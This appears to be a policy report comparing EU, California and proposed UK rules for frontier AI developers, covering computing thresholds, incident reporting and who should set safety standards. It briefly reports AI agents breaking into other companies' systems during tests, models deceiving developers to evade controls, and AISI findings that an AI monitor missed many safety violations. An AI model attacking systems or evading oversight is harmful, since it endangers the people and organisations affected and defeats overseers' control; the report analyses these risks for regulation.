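The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

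The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but a commissioner reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

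These requests come before any formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. AISI can ask a developer the same questions, but the developer can decline to answer.

The EU learned of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, the summer's most serious incident, no sooner than Britain did. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The attack happened in July, when the reporting duty already existed but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching it.

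### What SB 53 makes exact

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

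By the day it releases a new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results and how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

A clause like this would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, so a public preview would normally count as deployment. If the law had been in force and the model was above the computing threshold, Google's three-week delay would have breached it.

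The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis of an earlier draft, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the framework's content, and neither does the final law. A company must describe its thresholds and say how far it used outside evaluators, but it can choose its own thresholds and need not use outside evaluators at all. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits that July and removed it before the bill passed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS.

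The law penalises companies that break their own frameworks, so it can also discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one developer promises six weeks of testing by outside biologists and another promises "appropriate expert review". If both allow only two weeks for review, the first has broken the law but the second probably hasn't. The first could avoid this next time by publishing a vaguer framework, and would only have to explain the change.

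California's penalties depend on severity but cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million. California's penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller companies above the computing threshold must also report incidents.

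### Which incidents California has to hear about

Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

These deadlines are easy to check, but the definition they depend on is narrow. It covers loss of control, and theft of or tampering with model weights, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke such deception.

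No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, so California would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and made a catastrophe materially more likely. The state therefore does not require companies to report every case in which their agents break into another business.

In November 2026, a panel that Newsom had convened proposed widening the reporting duty and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The wider duty would probably matter more than the shorter deadline, because the deadline applies only to incidents that the law covers.

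AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their requirements differ, however. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and Illinois requires outside audits, according to CSIS.

### A computing threshold that frontier models stayed below

The 10^26 threshold seems well drafted because it has one meaning and developers can estimate before training whether they will exceed it. Legislators used computing power as a proxy for danger because, for years, the models trained with the most computing power were also the most capable.

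On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data that undermine that assumption. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included models that advanced the frontier and that many took far fewer operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

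SB 53 covers Anthropic if even one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the duties to publish a safety report and to report incidents apply only to new models above that threshold, so Anthropic could lawfully release a more capable model below it without doing either. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports anyway, so this gap matters more for a company that would rather not. A developer whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under the law, however capable those models are.

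The way SB 53 counts computing power leaves some doubt about which models it covers. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If Anthropic's figures left any of that out, some of its models might be above the threshold after all. The definition does not mention the computing power used on a larger model whose answers a developer uses to teach a smaller one. A company might put most of the computing power into the larger model, sell only the smaller one and argue that the smaller one is exempt.

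The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another American think tank, had warned soon after the law passed that more efficient training could put riskier models below the threshold. It said the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would already be exempt, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models.

A lower threshold would help for a while. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to produce this year and that better methods cut the amount by two-thirds each year. A model with that ability would need about 6.7 × 10^25 operations next year, which is below California's threshold. It would stay above the EU's threshold of 10^25 until the third year, when it would need about 7.4 × 10^24. By then, the EU's threshold would also cover many models that are well behind the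 frontier and, for most purposes, harmless.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The legislature would have to pass a new law to make any change. The European Commission can designate a smaller model under the existing EU AI Act, which is faster but gives a developer less notice.

### What a capability threshold would need

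The obvious alternative is to measure what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was discussing a related choice. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Lower is better. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

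| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold at a loss of 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the most capable of the four models. A threshold at a capability score of 140 would have covered o1 and o3. SB 53's measure, computing power, is better than loss in one respect, because it includes reinforcement learning, which produced much of the difference between these models. But more computing power does not reliably mean more ability either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less computing power in pretraining than its predecessor.

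A general score is still a poor guide to a particular danger. A model could do well on mathematics and programming but be little help with a pathogen, so a law aimed at biological weapons would need a biology test. Officials would also have to specify the test conditions, especially how much computing power the model may use, because AISI has found that models do better when given more computing power.

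Timing is harder to fix because a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training begins but learns what the model can do only afterwards. By then, someone could steal the model, or the company may already be using it internally. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can estimate computing power in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify than legislators probably expected, since McCandlish said that people usually overestimate how much Anthropic uses.

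Capability tests are also becoming less dependable. METR reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

A law could reduce these problems by using two thresholds. Annual spending on AI research, which Anthropic's draft bill uses, could determine which companies must test their models, and the test results would determine which models need extra protection. A company that trained efficiently would still have to test its models, while a large model with no dangerous abilities would be exempt from some duties. Kaplan also prefers a mixture of measures for limiting the pace of development, including capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded outside auditors and a delay before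 a new model helps to build its successor.

### The companies' push for industry-led standards

Soon after the AI Office sent its first requests, leading developers called for a larger role in setting safety standards in the EU. According to Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom". They also wanted more coordination on the pace of development.

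EU law provides for such standards. The code is a stopgap until European standards bodies agree technical standards for these models. A developer that meets an official standard will be legally presumed to comply, which the code's signatories are not. Whoever influences the standard will therefore have a large say in what the four duties mean.

Developers would bring expertise to that work, but also a conflict of interest. In November, California's panel recommended instead that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

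### The two laws beside the UK's arrangements

| | Act named | Threshold | Check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Test, reduce risks, secure the model and report incidents. The code sets out the steps | 10^25 operations, or designation. Developers set the acceptable level of risk | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on sale |
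| California | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each release, report incidents | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties. Developers set the acceptable level of risk | Public reports and summaries sent to the state. No compulsory outside test | Up to $1 million per violation |
| UK | Publish a framework and allow testing, both voluntary | None in law. Developers set the acceptable level of risk | AISI tests models if the developer agrees | None specific to frontier developers |

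The EU and California laws leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, as the UK does, so a British minister could not take that answer from either law. But a developer in the EU must defend its decision to an authority that can fine it, and one in California must at least publish its decision and act on it.

Britain already benefits in part from SB 53, because AISI's staff can read any framework that the law makes a company publish. They have no right to see the fuller reports that developers send to Brussels. Most of the largest developers already prepare those reports, so a British duty to send AISI a copy would add little work for them and no new format to the patchwork that Microsoft complained about.

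### Effects on safety so far

The only effects anyone can count are on disclosure: frameworks published, reports released on time and questions sent. These counts do not show whether models have become safer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says California still needs stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

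SB 53 was in force when the summer's break-ins happened and did not prevent them, but that does not show how many would have happened without it.

California's first official summary of incidents is due from January 2027. It will be anonymous and combine all companies' incidents, so readers will not be able to compare developers. No equivalent count exists from before the law, and because the definition of an incident is narrow, the total could be near zero even for a year as eventful as 2026.

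A better measure would be how long skilled testers need to defeat a model's safeguards, recorded the same way for models above and below the legal threshold, before and after the law took effect. AISI already times such attacks, but it would have to publish the results by model, which it has mostly not done.

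## Proposals for UK law and who would write the detail

In autumn 2026, more than two years after Labour promised a law on frontier developers, two parliamentary committees set out what a UK AI law should contain. Both want a new regulator that could stop a dangerous system from going on sale, but they leave most of the definitions, tests and deadlines to others. Ministers have not agreed to legislate.

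### Why the promised bill has not appeared

The bill began with a narrow purpose. In *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, Jackson (2025) describes one of its main aims as making companies keep their 2023 promises to let governments test models before release. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year.

In February 2025, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. At the Paris AI summit that month, US vice-president JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation", and Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said her committee had asked a minister whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk explained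 the missing bill. The timing fits the sources' account, although unnamed sources are weak evidence on their own.

Ministers were also trying to speed up economic growth. In October 2025, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the new year, according to a transcript from UK Parliament. The witness expected the bill to cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's", which was the government's description of its scope. In December, a minister told MPs that the government wanted to "balance growth and safety" and remain adaptable, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The minister also promoted an "AI growth lab", in which regulators would relax particular rules so businesses could test new products under supervision.

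A report by Microsoft, which sells AI, estimated that a five-year delay in rolling out AI across Britain would cost more than £150 billion. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of the promised bill, since a test before release might delay one model by a few weeks.

In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer said "We know what to do" and asked the government to put a set of principles into law, including transparency, accountability and interoperability (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These are about as broad as the five principles from 2023. Making them binding would give developers a stronger reason to follow them but would not make them easier to interpret.

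Andy Burnham's government inherited the promise in July. By December it still had no timetable for a dedicated bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### The government's case for waiting

Ministers argue that protecting people matters more than which legal mechanism is used. In September, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that people should have confidence in Britain's existing safeguards, according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*. In its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 20 November, the government emphasised the work of existing specialist regulators. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street.

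The Information Commissioner's Office has given ministers some support. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

British law applies directly to developers in some areas, including privacy. But the Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities, and private companies build nearly all AI. Strict liability for defective products, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists both limits among the gaps the committee found. More spending on cyber defence would help a hospital survive an attack, but it would not give officials any right to see what a developer knows.

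The government also argues that voluntary access has worked. AISI has tested dozens of models and persuaded companies to make changes, and in October 2026 ministers negotiated early access to the newest generation. A legal demand might have turned those talks into a dispute with Washington. But this record covers only developers that wanted to cooperate, so it is no guide to what AISI could do if a company found something alarming in its own model and preferred to keep it quiet.

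Asked on 30 November whether he would introduce an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. His practical reason is that companies sell the same models in many countries, so a British rule that conflicted with other countries' rules would add to the patchwork that Microsoft and Meta complained about.

Burnham hopes for an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. If Britain waited for that agreement and a bill then took a year to pass, it would become law in late 2028. After the Online Safety Act passed in October 2023, Ofcom needed 17 months to prepare the first enforceable duties on illegal content. At the same pace, frontier developers would face no enforceable British duty until about April 2030, after the next general election. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human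 control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait for the summit before acting. He has not said what would trigger a British law sooner.

Britain's experience also suggests that national rules can come first. The government wrote its AI cyber security code alone, and a European standards body later adopted it.

### One Act for every use of AI

The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single Act that would apply in every sector and at every stage, from design to use. Low-risk systems would have few requirements. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the Act would ban some practices.

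The possible bans cover subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and the development of very powerful AI that might evade human control. A public consultation would settle the details. An inspector could look for the first two in a product, but the ban on development would be much harder to enforce because it would have to apply before the model existed. AISI's research also shows that officials cannot yet measure reliably whether a model would evade control.

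The committee wanted broad principles in the Act and more detailed duties in codes of practice, so that officials could update the codes without a new Act. This resembles the sequence Schuett and colleagues recommended. The codes would be mandatory, and the new oversight body could punish companies that ignored them. The body could also test systems, block or withdraw them, keep a public record of incidents and order a remedy for someone who could not afford to go to court.

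The committee's recommendation on human involvement in automated decisions would leave a code to add much of the detail. Organisations that make decisions by computer often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who confirms each decision. The committee said that a person's mere presence is not meaningful involvement. If a clerk confirmed 200 automated benefit refusals an hour, or one every 18 seconds, the committee's wording would stop the organisation from using that clerk as a defence. It would leave open whether two minutes per case would be enough, or whether the clerk must have overturned some refusals.

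The most specific proposal for frontier developers would require them to submit new models to AISI for review, evaluation and testing, and would give AISI a basis in law. This would settle whether a company could withhold a model such as Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Developers also asked in February 2024 how long tests take and what happens after a fault. The proposal would not answer those questions, so a code would have to cover them too.

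The committee also asked for a timetable to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which Britain has signed. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it has not entered into force. Countries that join must "adopt or maintain measures" on aims such as transparency and accountability. Ratification would therefore bind the government to broad aims but leave it to decide what developers must do.

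### The business committee's ten gaps

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on dangerous systems and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from AISI. The Society for Computers & Law (SCL) reports that the regulator could require developers to have their safety claims independently checked. It could also pause risky training or testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services already on sale.

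The powers over training and testing would cover incidents such as the summer's OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, which happened during tests.

The committee rejected the idea that safety must come at the expense of growth. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that small businesses would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. The argument is plausible, but the £400 billion estimate does not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

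The committee listed ten gaps for ministers to fill. For each gap, the right-hand column gives an example of a detail that someone would still have to write.

| Gap | A detail the law or a code would need |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | How much help with a biological weapon is too much |
| No legal power to access models | Which versions officials can test, and for how long |
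| No independent checks of developers' safety claims | Whether the developer or the regulator picks the checker |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Which tests must run on a network with no internet connection |
| No compulsory, independently examined safety assessment before a high-risk system is deployed | What makes a system "high-risk" |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Whether an escape that harms nobody counts |
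| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | What evidence justifies a halt, and how fast a company can appeal |
| Too few safeguards for models that nobody can recall | Which extra tests come before a developer publishes a model's files |
| Poor arrangements for liability and redress | Who pays when one company's model fails inside another's product |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Whom employees can tell, despite a confidentiality agreement |

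The committee put definitions first, and filling several other gaps depends on them. A regulator that halted a model would struggle to defend its decision in court if no official had said how much danger was too much. But ministers could give AISI a right of access, require incident reports and protect whistleblowers without agreeing on that limit.

The committee also wanted a "material change" in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment. That phrase is likely to cause arguments because developers update their products constantly. Giving a chatbot a tool to run programs on a customer's computer would probably be a material change, but changing its tone of voice probably would not. A code could require developers to rerun a short set of tests after every update, and require a full assessment if any result changed by more than a stated amount.

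The committee proposed that ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting limits. The committee said that companies and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. This arrangement would give developers the public threshold they lack, provided that ministers wrote it precisely enough to use.

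### Two bills already before Parliament

The government supports the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The bill's 24-hour reporting duty falls on the organisation that suffers an attack. If an AI agent broke into a water company's computers, the water company would have to report the attack. The agent's developer would have no such duty unless it also ran a service that the bill covers.

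An amendment on AI incidents would therefore have to name developers as well as victims, cover escapes during tests, and specify whether reports go to AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre or a sector regulator. Burnham told MPs that the bill lets the government add requirements later but does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

Members of the House of Lords proposed "kill switch" amendments that would let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that the Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the system elsewhere.

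The Cabinet Office's argument holds for a model running in Texas, but it is weaker for an agent that runs in a British data centre and attacks British hospitals, because disconnecting the data centre could at least slow the attack. The amendment would still need to set how sure a minister must be before ordering a disconnection, since the same data centre may also host the hospitals' records.

The other bill would ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced it in September as a private member's bill, meaning the government did not propose it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities as they do their jobs.

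That definition depends on what a system can do, so it would not have the loophole that efficient training creates in California's law. But it is hard to apply. A model that could take a government department offline might already qualify, although few people would call it superintelligent. A developer would also have to predict before training whether the finished system could do such damage.

The bill would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to superintelligence. Almost any large data centre might count, so ministers would have to decide which ones to cover. The bill's supporters could reply that an imprecise ban is better than none when the danger is permanent loss of control. That is a serious argument for acting early, but companies would still need to know which experiments were banned.

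The Commons was due to debate the bill on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected the bill to make little progress without government backing, since private members' bills rarely become law.

### Who could write and update the detail

The proposals would give the unfinished details to different people. Five options have support in Britain or elsewhere.

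| Who writes the detail | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Democratic authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers and Parliament | Limited, so they would rely on AISI | Separate from developers, but open to lobbying and diplomatic pressure | Slow for an Act, faster for regulations made under one | Strongest |
| A new regulator | It would have to recruit | Strong if the law protects its budget and appointments | Moderate, because it would have to consult | Parliament sets its powers and can question it |
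| AISI with legal powers | Strongest in government | Close to the prime minister and used to cooperating with developers | Fast for tests, slower for decisions that companies can appeal against | Through the prime minister |
| An industry-funded body | Strong, with developers' own staff | Weak unless outsiders control it | Fast | None unless Parliament grants it |
| Licensed private assessors | Varies between firms | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Fast | Indirect, through the licence |

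Ministers and Parliament have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but if they word a rule vaguely, they can hand that decision to someone else without noticing. Suppose ministers banned models that can break into a well-defended network "at low cost". On AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in twelve out of twelve runs, and the fastest successful run cost about $50. A tester who capped spending at $40 per run might have recorded no successes, so whoever chose the cap would in practice have decided whether the model was legal.

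Politicians also face pressure from abroad. If the anonymous accounts from 2025 are correct, ministers delayed the whole bill for diplomatic reasons, and they could delay an inconvenient threshold for the same reasons.

**A new regulator** could be less exposed to those pressures, but it would take time to build and would need the same scarce specialists as AISI and the companies. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one body could understand every industry that uses AI, from healthcare to legal services, and warn of one-size-fits-all rules. Computer Weekly reported that existing regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights they needed to cooperate more closely.

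This objection applies mostly to the human rights committee's version, which would cover every sector. The business committee's regulator would deal with high-risk systems and could leave recruitment software to the regulators that already understand it. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the regulator's staff could be small.

**Giving AISI legal powers** would avoid building a regulator from scratch. A supporter of the ban on superintelligence argued on LabourList that AISI's technical expertise makes it well placed to become the regulator and enforce the ban. The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 warning about losing companies' trust is an argument against giving AISI these powers.

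Companies' trust matters less than it did in 2024, now that it has not guaranteed access to every new model. But another difficulty is that AISI belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also handles relations with the American president. If that office blocked an American model, a developer might reasonably ask whether the decision was based on science or diplomacy.

The human rights committee's plan offers a compromise, because AISI could have the right to test models without the power to ban them. It could demand a model and publish its findings, and a separate regulator could decide what to do. A developer would then discuss its weaknesses with staff who do not set its fine, but it would still be somewhat cautious because the regulator could read the findings.

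**An industry-funded body** is the option closest to the companies. Demis Hassabis proposed one in July 2026, shortly before he stepped down as head of Google's AI work. Developers know their models best, and a standards body that used their engineers could revise a test within weeks. Competitors might also accept a common method more readily if they had helped design it.

Industry could fund an AI standards body without controlling it. The Financial Conduct Authority is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, but Parliament sets its powers and the Treasury appoints its board. An AI standards body would need similar protection. If developers appointed its board and could withdraw their funding, they could weaken a threshold that their next model was about to cross. Four developers have already weakened their own promises to pause. The body could safely write test methods long before the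 public had reason to trust it to set the limits.

Under the original version of SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, **licensed private assessors** would have written detailed safety standards and certified the AI developers that met them. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. The state would have licensed the assessors and could have withdrawn the licence of any that did its job badly.

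Competing assessors might develop better tests than a single public body. They might also compete to be lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. Developers could also exploit honest mistakes. If each of five assessors had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a developer that consulted all five and published only the best answer would have about a 41% chance of getting it certified. A British version could prevent this by having the regulator assign the assessor, or by making developers disclose every assessment they commission.

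The legal defence is the part of the proposal most attractive to companies, but it also creates the most risk for everyone else. A patient injured by an AI product could lose a claim because a private firm had misunderstood the model and approved it.

Ministers could divide the work among several of these bodies, with Parliament setting the limit, AISI designing the test and licensed firms running it, but each handover would take time. If AISI found in March that a test no longer worked and ministers did not approve its replacement until September, developers would spend six months subject to a test that officials knew did not work. The law could let AISI replace such a test immediately and give ministers a fixed period to object.

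### How far a British law would reach abroad

Parliament can set conditions for anyone who sells in Britain, wherever they are based. Most frontier developers are American, but they have British customers and many have London offices, so a regulator could fine them or restrict their sales. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which makes it the easiest to regulate. A law that in practice bound only Google DeepMind would disadvantage it against its American rivals.

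Collecting a fine from a company with little business in Britain can be slow. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview argued that British data protection law did not apply to it, and the two sides were still disputing this in October 2025, when an appeal tribunal sided with the regulator.

A large developer is more likely to comply, but perhaps only in Britain. Suppose a company earns £30 billion a year, £1 billion of it in Britain, and expects a new model to raise its revenue by a tenth. Delaying the model by a month everywhere would cost it £250 million in revenue, while delaying it only in Britain would cost about £8 million. If British law required an extra month of testing, the company would probably launch elsewhere on time. A criminal overseas could then use the model to attack a British hospital before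 it was available to British customers.

UK duties would differ in how far they protect people abroad and in how easily the UK could enforce them on foreign companies. Meta told MPs that it does not build country-specific models, so a required safeguard built into the model itself would probably protect people everywhere. A company could meet a duty to filter answers, however, by adding a filter for British users only. Reports would be the easiest to obtain from abroad, because producing them costs little compared with losing the British market. Stopping a training run in an American data centre would be the hardest, and the American government could object.

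The government therefore has some reason to want other countries to join in. If a group of countries accounted for £10 billion of the company's revenue, a month's delay in all of them would cost it about £83 million, ten times as much as a delay in Britain alone. The company would then have more reason to finish the tests before launching anywhere.

### The four guardrails of 30 November

Burnham presented his plan for such an agreement to the Liaison Committee. He called it the Manchester Compact and gave it four guardrails:

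- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the business committee's report had set out many of these principles two weeks earlier. Burnham did not adopt the committee's proposals for a regulator or a power to halt training.

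The guardrails are principles, and each leaves developers much to guess. "Quick" could mean the 24 hours in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill or the 15 days that California allows for most incidents. Both governments could sign the compact without changing anything. Independent checks could mean testing a model without its safeguards or only meeting the developer's staff.

The guardrail on control has a more basic problem. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell of AISI had told Burnham in a letter the day before that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. Taken as a strict rule, "AI does what we want" would therefore rule out every frontier model. It makes sense as an aim, supported by more exact duties on testing and monitoring.

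Even those duties need careful drafting. AISI had tested how well GPT-6.2 Astra could review records of other AI activity for known safety violations. It missed them in 19% of the records, and in 51% when it could also read the written reasoning of the model under review. Without that result, officials might easily have assumed that more information helps a monitor, and written a rule requiring developers to supply the reasoning.

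AISI is supposed to fill in some of the detail. The government promised that the institute would publish proposals for international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14–15 December. The proposals had not appeared by early December, so nobody outside government could tell whether they would contain deadlines, test methods or thresholds. Other governments would have little time to study them before the meeting.

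A different document, the Dumfries House Principles, appeared first. Technology companies backed it on 4 December at a reception hosted by King Charles at Buckingham Palace. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the ten principles, and the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. One principle calls for developers and the organisations that use their systems to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A company could accept that principle and still dispute, after an accident, whether the harm was foreseeable and what share of responsibility was proportionate. The principles are voluntary and are not meant to shape future regulation, so they are no substitute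 for AISI's standards.

More exact standards may be harder to agree. The G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. According to the Associated Press, President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain might persuade him to sign wording as loose as the four guardrails, but agreeing to a fixed reporting deadline or a compulsory test would mean accepting the kind of control he has dismissed.

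The government has also talked about a coalition of willing countries. The coalition could agree on firmer standards without waiting for the United States, and require companies to meet them to sell in its members' markets. But it would have no authority over how American companies train their models in the United States, which is where Burnham fears AI could begin to improve itself without human control.
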